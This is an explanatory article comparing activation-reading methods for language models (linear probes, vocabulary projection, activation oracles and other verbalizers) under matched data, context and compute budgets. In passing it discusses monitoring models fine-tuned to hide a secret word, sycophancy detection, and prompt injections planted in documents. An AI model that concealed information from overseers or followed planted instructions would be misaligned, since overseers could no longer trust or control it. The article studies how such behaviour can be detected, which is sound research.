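# Comparing linear probes, small nonlinear probes, vocabulary projection and other activation decoders on matched budgets

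## The methods compared and the four budgets to hold equal

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them over many steps, and ends with a score for every word or word-piece that could come next. Researchers read the numbers in between, called activations, to find out what the model represents but does not write down, such as whether it represents a statement as false or what hidden instruction it is following. Some reading methods are small trained classifiers. Others reuse the model's own output layer, or pass the activations to a second language model that describes them in words. These methods need vastly different amounts of resources, and published rankings are often based on tests where one method had more resources than another. A comparison on matched budgets gives every method the same examples, text, activations and amount of computation, so that differences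 in the scores reflect the methods rather than the resources they were given.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Given the fragment "The capital of France is", a language model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This fragment has five, one per word. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer computes an update at every token position and adds it to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its output matrix to get a score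 for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. At the position of "is", the score for "Paris" should be high.

Unless stated otherwise, an activation is the residual stream at one token position and one layer. The fragment's 5 tokens and GPT-2's 48 layers therefore give 240 activations, which differ in what information they can carry. Every layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and in models of this kind they move it only from earlier tokens to later ones. Because "France" comes after "capital" and before "is", the activation at "is" is the only one of those two that can carry information about "France". The choice of which positions and layers to read can by itself decide a comparison. The model under study is called the target model, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

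### Four ways of reading an activation

A linear probe takes an activation *h* and returns the score *w·h + b*, a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. To train one, a researcher runs the target model on labelled texts (true and false statements, say), stores the activations, and fits *w* and *b* so that the score separates the labels. For GPT-2, the probe has 1,601 trained numbers. With more than two classes, the probe becomes softmax(*Wh + b*), where the softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method in this form for image classifiers. It compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. It also noted that the fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. *Probing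 Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on static word vectors.

A small nonlinear probe has the same input, labels and kind of output as a linear probe, with one or two hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer of 64 units, a probe for GPT-2 has about 102,500 trained parameters. Another variety learns attention weights over token positions so that it can combine several activations. The added flexibility can greatly improve accuracy. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output head to do division modulo 97. In some training runs, that head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. This is a toy case, and ordinary language models have a linear output layer, which Saurez and colleagues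 argue forces features into a form that linear methods can read. A nonlinear probe can also memorise its training examples, so its capacity needs a separate check.

Vocabulary projection needs no labels. It multiplies an activation from an intermediate layer by the target model's output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and at "is" one would look for the layer where "Paris" scores highest. The plain form, the logit lens, requires no training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) added a learned affine correction (a matrix multiplication and a shift) for each layer. To use either lens as a classifier, one has to pick tokens that stand for the labels, such as "true" and "false".

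A verbalizer is a language model that receives activations as part of its input and produces text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a passage is positive in sentiment. At each placeholder, the method takes an activation from the target model, rescales it to the length of the vector already in the verbalizer's residual stream, and adds it to that vector. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained mostly on questions with answers. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, prompt an unmodified model. A natural language autoencoder learns to write descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. Because a verbalizer produces free text, it takes further work to turn its output into a number that can be compared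 with a probe's.

### Data splits and the AUC

Researchers split the labelled examples into three sets when fitting a probe. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as which layer to read or how to word a question, and report the score on the test set. That score is trustworthy only if nobody used the test set to fit the probe or make choices.

A test is in-distribution if its examples come from the same source as the training examples, such as film reviews for both, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. The same test can be in-distribution for one method and out-of-distribution for another. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from ordinary models, then tested them on models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. That test would be much easier for a probe trained on labelled activations from the fine-tuned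 models, so a higher score for the probe would be weak evidence that it extracts more information.

For yes/no properties the usual measure here is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

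Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.75; chance is 0.5. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't require a threshold between "yes" and "no". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83 for the same oracle on a task about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The oracle defaulted to "No", but the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated most of the cases. Next to a probe with a fitted threshold, its accuracy would have made it look useless, largely because of this default rather than an inability to read the activations.

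### Why the baseline is a cheap probe

Once the activations are on disk, fitting a linear probe takes almost no compute, and because the probe is only a weighted sum, it has little capacity to compute the answer itself. If it scores as well as a verbalizer on equal terms, there is no evidence from that comparison that the verbalizer extracts more information. The verbalizer may still be more convenient, because an oracle takes new questions in plain English, while a probe requires someone to define the property in advance and label examples of it, a limitation that Belinkov stresses. But this convenience is separate from how much information a method extracts, and a higher score on an unequal test is not evidence of it.

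Linear probes are a hard baseline to beat. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles narrowly on tasks about models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. These oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly exceeded them. Saurez and colleagues cite evaluations in which sparse autoencoders, which decompose an activation into many rarely active features, also do not consistently outperform simple linear methods. Oracles can even do worse than probes: *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, notes that a concept may be linearly decodable from an activation while the oracle still fails to put it into words. When an oracle does not mention a concept, a probe can therefore be used to check, with little compute, whether the activation contained it.

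### The four budgets

Training data, the most visible budget, covers the task labels and everything else a method learned from. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples, some 65 million tokens, while a probe might get a few hundred labels. The probe still has one advantage, since its labels come from the task under test and the oracle may have had none for that task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) partly equalizes the data by retraining three verbalizers on the same set, each with the recipe from its original paper, and selecting the best layer for each on the validation set. Patchscopes and SelfIE have no training step and share only the test set, so the data budgets match only among the trained methods.

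Context access means the text that a method can reach, either directly or through activations. It is easy to misjudge because attention carries information from earlier text into later activations. One of the tests that Bauer and colleagues built takes activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier passages, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. A text-only baseline, which gets text but no activations, could not tell the cases apart if it received only those identical tokens. The oracle would then outperform it by drawing on text that the baseline never had, so a fair comparison requires giving the baseline the earlier passages too.

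Activation volume is the number of activation vectors per example, counted over positions and layers. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran two verbalizers in their standard settings. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, takes the activations of all tokens at a layer, while Patchscopes takes the activation of one token. On questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, LIT averaged 0.64 with Llama-3.1-8B and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. The gap cannot be attributed to training alone, because the number of vectors also differed. More volume helped in a task where an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested scored 1.26 out of 5 with the final token's activation and 2.10 with the activations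 of the last 50 tokens.

Matching the number of vectors is not enough if they come from different places in the model. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares its own methods with another verbalizer, Oracle Lens, at one shared activation. The code used two numbering schemes, and the input to block 45 in one was the output of layer 44 in the other, so matching the numbers would have compared neighbouring layers.

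Compute includes the search for good settings as well as the final training run. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, to train an oracle for Qwen3-8B, and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. A linear probe on a few thousand stored activations usually takes seconds or minutes to train on a laptop. Tuning can be much easier to overlook. For their tests on secret-keeping models, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that did better on validation prompts. This is legitimate, but a competing method with a single fixed prompt has had less tuning.

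This budget should also include the number of attempts. Li and colleagues followed earlier practice for Patchscopes and inserted the activation into every layer of the verbalizer, which gives one output per layer. They counted a question as solved if any of these outputs contained the answer, whereas LIT had only one output per question. Their comparison therefore favoured LIT on activations and Patchscopes on attempts, and we can't tell from the two averages how far these advantages cancel out.

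### Three claims that a score may be used for

Researchers use such scores to argue that information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, or that the activations add to what can be learned from the text alone. Each claim needs a different comparison.

To test whether information is present, researchers compare a method's score on held-out examples with chance and with the score the same method gets from a control, such as random labels or an untrained copy of the network. The controls are necessary because probes can score well even on untrained networks, so a good score on a trained network doesn't prove that training put the information there. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained digit-recognition network, passing the test images through its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%.

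There is also a theoretical reason to be careful with the word "present". If *X* is the property, *Y* all the activations of one layer and *Z* those of the next, the data processing inequality states that

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another. A later layer works only from what the earlier one passed on, so it cannot contain more information about the property. Probes nevertheless tend to do better in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio saw the validation error of their probes drop from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last of the 16 blocks. What had changed was how easily a linear classifier could extract the information. In practice, then, "present" means that a given method can extract the information on a given budget, and the claim is incomplete without the budget.

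No reading method can establish whether the model uses the information, however high its score. Naseem's (2026) survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists the lack of causal guarantees as a limitation of probes. Testing for use requires changing the activations and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. Belinkov's review describes two such experiments, with contrasting results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions the probes relied on. They found that removing a property could do little damage to the model's predictions even when the property was easy to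 read.

To show that activations add information beyond the text, a method must beat a text-only baseline that gets the same text and, where it is trained, the same training data. Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer's underlying model the original text and the question, with no activations and no extra training. With Llama-3.1-8B this baseline averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, and with Ministral-8B it averaged 0.68 to LIT's 0.61. LIT's answers were often right, but on these questions they offered nothing that the prompt didn't already provide. One explanation is text inversion, in which a verbalizer in effect reconstructs the input from the activations and answers from the reconstruction. The activations may still hold information beyond the text, since these questions didn't require any.

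What counts as "adding to the text" depends on who is reading it. The target model computes its activations from the text with fixed weights, so a text-only baseline built on the same model can compute them internally, as Bauer and colleagues point out. If such a baseline matched an oracle on every task, they would still value the oracle for showing whether a specific activation contains a specific piece of information, but they concede that it would be no more useful than the text for monitoring a model.

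## Choosing a task and controlling for what the text already says

When choosing a task for comparing reading methods, researchers should first find out whether someone who sees only the text could do it. If anyone can tell from a film review that the reviewer enjoyed the film, a probe or verbalizer that gives the same answer shows that the activations retain what the text says, but not that they contain anything more. Researchers can still use such a task to compare how well two methods recover the same information.

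Li and colleagues call information privileged when a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting. This is a demanding definition. If *T* is the text and *H* the activations, the target model computes *H* from *T* with fixed weights, so for any property *X*

I(*X*; *H* | *T*) = 0

The equation means that once *T* is known, *H* adds no information about *X*. Activations can still help in two situations. The first is when the reader can't repeat the target model's computation, or can extract the answer much more easily from the activations than from the text. Conditional probing measures this kind of help by checking whether adding activations to text features improves a probe. The second is when the reader doesn't know the weights and *X* depends on them, for instance because a developer has fine-tuned the model on a secret. *X*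 then varies from model to model while *T* stays the same, so the equation no longer applies.

### Controls that get no activations

The control that needs the least compute is a word-frequency classifier. It represents each text by how often each word occurs, usually giving rare words more weight, and fits a logistic regression to the same labels that the probe gets, so the label budgets match exactly. Suppose the deceptive transcripts in a dataset mention money more often than the honest ones. A probe could reach a high AUC by detecting mentions of money instead of deception, and the word-frequency classifier would do about as well, which would expose the problem. The classifier trains in seconds and tests whether word frequencies alone predict the labels, but it misses cues that depend on word order or on knowledge of the world.

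Even cruder controls can be strong. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of the activation at every token of transcripts involving attacks or concealment. They then tested how well each of thirteen signals, computed from the target model's predictions, attention and activations, predicts where a description will mention the threat. A logistic regression given only a token's position and its place in the chat format had a higher AUC than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. The regression had an advantage because it was trained on labels, which were used for the single signals only to decide whether high or low values predicted a mention. Still, without this baseline, readers could easily have credited the model's internals with predictive power that the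 transcript's layout already provides.

A more capable text-only control is a language model prompted with the text and the question. It needs no labels and can use its world knowledge to answer questions whose answers follow from the text but aren't stated there. In what they call an anecdotal experiment, Karvonen and colleagues observed that their oracle could identify hallucinations from a single activation, but that simple prompting also detected them well. But the prompted model has not been trained on the task. A verbalizer is trained to give short, direct answers, while a chat model may ramble or refuse, so the verbalizer can score higher for reasons unrelated to the activations.

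A text-trained twin removes that difference. It starts from the same model as the verbalizer and trains on the same questions with the same objective, but it gets the text, including everything before the activation's position, instead of the activations. The twin takes about as much compute to train as the verbalizer, which may be why few studies include one.

All three controls replace the activations with text. The no-activation ablation instead gives an already trained verbalizer only the question. Any correct answers then come from the wording of the question, the verbalizer's own knowledge or the frequency of the answers. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, argue that this should be a standard check, and it takes so little compute that there is little reason to omit it.

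### A text-only prompt that ties with a verbalizer

On the six tasks that Li and colleagues used, LIT and a text-only prompt both averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. LIT is a verbalizer that was trained on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations. Each item pairs a fragment of text with a question about the thing it mentions. In one task, for example, the fragment is about the back of a New Zealand coin and the question asks for the country's currency. The other five tasks ask for a dish's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation of a star. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens of output.

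LIT and the prompt tie partly because the average gives every task equal weight. LIT did significantly better on athletes' positions (0.66 to 0.59) and sports (0.84 to 0.76), and significantly worse on dishes (0.45 to 0.58). The two athlete tasks contain 2,432 of the 3,636 questions, and the dish task only 36. If every question had equal weight, LIT would score about 0.71 and the prompt about 0.66.

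Li and colleagues point out that the 20-token limit penalises wordy answers, and only LIT had been trained on short ones, so this gap should not be read as evidence of privileged information. The result for sports also reverses with a second model, Ministral-8B, where LIT scores 0.78 and the prompt scores 0.83. The safest conclusion is that these questions can be answered about as well from the text as from the activations, and that a good score on them is weak evidence of what the target model knows.

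The Patchscopes average is less stable than the others. It rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues reran the experiment with their released code, processing the inputs one after another instead of in parallel on several processors. They attributed this to non-determinism. Interpreting a difference of 0.1 between Patchscopes and another method therefore requires repeated runs.

### Answering from a reconstruction of the text

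The tie shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but a verbalizer receives only activations and might not be able to recover the text from them. Li and colleagues therefore trained separate models, called inverters, on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild the input text from the target model's layer-15 activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model that saw no activations.

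The reconstruction from the activations at all positions was almost verbatim, with a BLEU score of 95 (BLEU measures overlap in word sequences and has a maximum of 100). The better of two inverters scored only 13 from a single activation, typically keeping the structure of the text but losing the names. For example, a fragment about a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year.

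Answers were more accurate when the reconstruction was better. The Llama model averaged 0.64 over the six tasks from all positions, the same as LIT, and about 0.31 from a single activation. The single-activation score is below Patchscopes in its standard setting but well above the roughly 0.10 that Patchscopes reached with only one attempt per question. Li and colleagues write that inversion always wins when both methods read only layer 15, but LIT still leads on the two athlete tasks, by 0.68 to 0.58 and 0.83 to 0.76.

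The same experiment includes something close to a text-trained twin, a Llama model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on LatentQA with the text in place of the activations. Answering from the near-verbatim reconstructions, it averaged 0.54, worse than the model without this training, mainly because its score on sports fell to 0.39. A twin is therefore not necessarily the harder baseline to beat, so it makes sense to run the plain prompt too.

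These results show that a system that only reconstructed its input could score as well as LIT, not that LIT works this way. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses reconstruction as a method. An inverter rebuilds texts of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation, without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this scored 0.46, against 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.49 for the best of the retrained verbalizers. Further training on pairs of better and worse reconstructions raised the score to 0.61, but the model that supplied the training rewards also judged the final answers, so this gain is probably somewhat inflated. Explicit inversion is evidently competitive when the questions come from the source texts, as they did in this benchmark. It also lets a person read the reconstruction and see which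 details were lost.

### Facts that only the target model has learned

Testing whether a decoder reads the model or just its input requires questions that can't be answered from the input alone. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA for this purpose. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and had language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each person. They fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. At test time the target model read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to supply that person's attributes.

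PersonaQA has three versions, which differ in how much can be guessed from a person's name. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the same facts at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up, including the names and the answers. Gravos Brixuna, for instance, comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

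LIT named the right country for 72% of the people in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. On the fantasy data, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero for all six attributes. Li and colleagues also scored LIT's answers for the target model trained on shuffled facts against the original, unshuffled facts, and its accuracy on countries rose to 94%. The 72% therefore probably came from LIT guessing a plausible country from each name, and what the target model had learned about the person made almost no difference.

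Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled data, with 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, but it had 32 attempts per question. A plain Llama model given 32 attempts but no activations got 0.19 on both.

The zeros on the fantasy data are hard to interpret because the facts may not have been in the activations the verbalizer was given. The target model had learned the facts, since it completed sentences about the people correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. (By the strict definition, this also means that the facts aren't privileged, because anyone could get them by asking the target model.) But there is no obvious reason why the model would retrieve a person's favourite drink when it has just read their name, and if it hasn't retrieved it, no method could read the drink from that activation. The zeros are evidence against the verbalizer only if some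 other method succeeds on the same activations.

### The probe beside the verbalizers

A linear probe is the natural candidate, but it needs several examples of every answer. Li and colleagues therefore made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They fine-tuned the target model on all 200 people and the verbalizer's base model on a subset, then trained the verbalizer on LatentQA as before. For the probe, they trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation at layer 15, using 160 people for training and 40 for testing. They also ran the verbalizers on a target model that had never seen the fantasy data. The table shows both experiments, and the means are simple averages of the six rows.

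| Attribute | Probe | LIT | LIT, untaught target | Patchscopes | Patchscopes, untaught target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music genre | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
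| Mean | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The verbalizers' scores have risen from zero to the level of the probe or better. This can't be evidence that they read the target model's knowledge, because they score just as well when that model has no information about the people. They don't even need to have learned who likes what, because each attribute has at most ten possible answers, and a verbalizer that has learned the list of fantasy foods will often name the right one by luck.

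The probe learns only from its 160 labelled examples, so Li and colleagues argue that its score is more likely to come from the activations. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. Random guessing among ten answers gives 0.10, and always giving the most common answer could do better, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline. A score of 0.20 means 8 of 40 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.32. For country, music genre and board game, the interval includes 0.10. The intervals for the other three attributes are above 0.10, but it's unclear whether their scores would beat always giving the most common answer. Running the same probe on the untaught target model would have settled this with little extra work.

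The probe was also at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to what the activations contain. It had to fit 4,096 weights per answer from 160 examples, and Li and colleagues stopped fitting after five iterations, probably too few to converge. It read one activation, whereas LIT read the activations of all tokens. For countries there was little to find, since the target model itself recalled only 20% of them, against 78% or more for each of the other attributes.

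The scoring rules also differ. The probe had to choose one answer from the list. The verbalizers wrote free text and were right if the answer occurred anywhere in the first 20 tokens, and Patchscopes had its usual 32 attempts. If those attempts were independent, a 1.3% chance of naming the right answer on each would produce a score of about 0.35. The table therefore can't rank the three methods, but it is quite strong evidence that a verbalizer familiar with the possible answers can appear to read information that the model doesn't contain.

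Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on their own 100-person version of the shuffled dataset. On the open-weight models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained verbalizer and about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, and the choice of training data made no clear difference. They couldn't train a probe for comparison because many answers occurred only three to five times. The target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but fell to near chance when asked about the same facts in yes/no form, so it is unclear how high a perfect reader of the activations could score.

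The increase from 5% to 14% suggests that the oracles extracted something, as Karvonen and colleagues conclude. However, the untrained verbalizer is a weak baseline, because training also teaches an oracle to give short answers of the expected kind, and some of these will be right by chance. A better baseline would be the same oracle reading the target model as it was before fine-tuning.

### Tasks that text inversion can't solve

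About 600,000 of the million examples that Karvonen and colleagues used to train activation oracles involve predicting the tokens before or after an activation. Jakkli and colleagues argue that this training lets an oracle answer many questions by text inversion, which means paraphrasing the nearby text. Researchers have devised three kinds of test to control for this, which differ in how much they exclude.

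One control is to take activations from identical tokens in different earlier contexts. For example, two chains of thought might both contain the words "that means we only need to", one in a puzzle with all the necessary information and one in a puzzle with a piece missing. If the oracle's answer changes between the two, it can't merely have reconstructed the tokens it reads from, but it may still have reconstructed the earlier text.

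Another option is to ask about a continuation that the target model hasn't written yet. Bauer and colleagues built a training set this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part that is meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing LatentQA with this set raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. The answer can't be copied from the first part, but a good reader may still be able to predict it. Each question set therefore needs a text-only baseline, since the language model that wrote the questions can be wrong about how hard they are to answer from the text.

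The strictest tests, such as PersonaQA, use knowledge that exists only in the target model's weights, so even a complete reconstruction of the input doesn't help. These tests must still rule out guessing from a short list of answers, which was the flaw in the fantasy comparison, and getting the target model to reveal the answer. Karvonen and colleagues made the second harder by using models trained to keep a secret. In the Taboo game, where a model gives hints about a word it must never say, their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Black-box methods can still extract secrets from these models, though. The most successful one had the model continue a sentence beginning with "The secret is", and it did better than the oracle on one of three secret-keeping tasks.

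On tasks where inversion can't help, the evidence is mixed. Jakkli and colleagues tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three such tasks, and they performed at or near chance on all of them. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of the answer, the oracles produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was. When the model changed its answer to please the user, the oracles couldn't reliably recognise a chain of thought that justified the new answer without mentioning the user. When the model was given a logic puzzle with key information missing, the oracles couldn't identify what it was confused about.

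As Bauer and colleagues object, the oracle's default to "No" may explain much of the flattery result, but it can't explain the arithmetic result, because the answers there were numbers.

The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course. But when Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations. When they asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered largely from what it had learned in its own pretraining, much as LIT did with the names in PersonaQA. The oracles also had some successes, such as detecting artificial changes to the target model's activations before any effect showed in its output. Jakkli and colleagues regard the limitations as fixable, and their results concern one family of released oracles, not activation reading in general.

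The clearest positive result comes from Torrielli and colleagues, who applied natural language autoencoders to Taboo models. They fine-tuned copies of four base models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", for twelve models in total, and left the verbalizers unchanged. The copies of each base model read the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. On these prompts, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

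The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies, so neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge and preferences could have revealed which word was right. The difference must have come from the activations. The design avoids the main weaknesses of PersonaQA, because the other copies' words show how often a correct answer would occur by chance. It is still a favourable case, since each model had been trained on one narrow behaviour centred on a single word. Karvonen and colleagues say of their own, similar tests that more realistic training changes a model in richer ways, and that success on clean examples may not carry over.

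### The text-trained twin and the value of location

These results concern models with something hidden in their weights. For an ordinary model whose weights the reader shares, the most demanding comparison is with the text-trained twin, but there is little evidence from it. Bauer and colleagues tested the original oracle on explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. Given the activations of about 20 tokens, the oracle did as well as Qwen3-8B prompted with only the text, and with 50 it did better. But only the oracle had been trained for such questions, so a comparison with a text-trained twin would be needed to tell how much of its lead came from the activations.

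Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a twin with the same objective as the oracle, giving it the whole context up to the relevant point. It performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain about the run to offer it as strong evidence, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding that oracles add nothing. But the result is what one would expect if the twin, being the same model, can compute the relevant activations itself. Anyone who claims that an oracle improves on reading the text needs to make this comparison.

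Even if the result held up, an oracle could still show where the model represents information that also appears in the text. A twin can detect that a transcript contains a malicious instruction, but it can't show whether the model still represents that instruction 200 tokens later, or at which layer it becomes readable, because those are questions about particular activations.

A claim about location needs a different control, which is to apply the same method at other positions. Torrielli and colleagues made this comparison for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a document for the model to read. Descriptions of activations from inside the planted text mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of activations from elsewhere in the same user message. This is not evidence of privileged information, because the attack was visible in the text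 and a verbalizer that only repeated nearby words would show the same pattern. To show that the model carries the instruction forward, one would have to find it at later positions and check that it disappears from them when the planted text is removed.

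## Fitting the linear probe properly

A badly fitted linear probe makes every method compared with it look better. Li and colleagues, for example, stopped fitting their probe after five iterations. Fitting a probe well involves several choices, and a poor one can distort the score without causing a visible error.

### From stored activations to a test score

The researcher first runs the target model over the labelled texts and stores one activation per text, always from the same layer and token position. The researcher then splits the texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping everything from one source together. Suppose a deception dataset has 100 scenarios with ten paraphrases of each, and the paraphrases of each scenario share a label. A random split would put versions of nearly every scenario in both the training and the test set, so the probe could score well by matching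 scenarios instead of detecting deception. Taking several activations from one document creates the same problem. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) used 1.42 million token positions from 118,563 documents, about twelve per document, and split them by document. If a random split gives a much higher score than a grouped one, near-duplicates probably explain the difference.

Standardisation comes next. For each coordinate *j* of an activation *h*, the researcher subtracts the training mean *mⱼ* and divides by the training standard deviation *sⱼ*:

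*xⱼ* = (*hⱼ* − *mⱼ*) / *sⱼ*

The researcher then fits the probe on the training set with several strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and keeps the strength with the highest validation AUC. After that, the researcher keeps everything fixed, including the means and standard deviations, and runs the probe once on the test set. In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves in turn as the validation set, the researcher has to recompute the means and standard deviations each time without the held-out part.

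### Two ways of choosing the direction

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*(*w·xᵢ* + *b*))) + ‖*w*‖² / (2*C*)

where *yᵢ* is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The first term is small when the examples are far on the correct side of the boundary. The second is the penalty, which grows with the squared length of *w*. A smaller *C* means a stronger penalty.

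A difference-in-means probe needs no optimisation. Its direction runs from the average negative activation to the average positive one:

*w* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the two class means, *μ*₊ − *μ*₋, as its direction. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes a version that corrects for correlations between coordinates, *w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This version is equivalent to classical linear discriminant analysis.

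A two-dimensional example shows why the correction matters. Suppose the positive class has mean (1, 0) and the negative class has mean (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference-in-means direction is (2, 0), which gives the second coordinate no weight because its mean is the same in both classes. The corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), which uses the second coordinate to estimate the noise in the first and subtract it.

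The difference in means classifies a negative example at (0.2, 1) as positive, because 0.2 is above zero. The corrected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, which correctly classifies it as negative. If both classes are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.92 for the difference in means and 0.99 for the corrected direction. Logistic regression also approaches the corrected direction, given enough examples and a weak penalty.

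With plenty of labels, logistic regression is the better default. With very few, the correlations it exploits may be accidents of the sample, and the difference in means has the advantage of having no penalty to tune. The direction found by logistic regression approaches the difference in means as the penalty gets stronger, so a search that includes very small values of *C* (strong penalties) covers something close to both methods.

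Correlations can also be estimated without labels. Kim and colleagues standardise activations and then whiten them, using a linear transformation that reduces the correlations between coordinates. They can compute both steps from unlabelled text. A difference-in-means probe on fully whitened activations ranks examples exactly as the corrected version does. Any extra unlabelled text used for this should count towards the probe's data budget.

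### More dimensions than examples

An activation from Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 coordinates, while a probe often has at most a thousand labelled examples. When there are more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect training score isn't evidence that the activations encode the label. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression has no best solution in this case, because doubling the weights of a perfectly separating probe always reduces the loss. The penalty makes the solution unique and favours directions that separate the classes without large weights.

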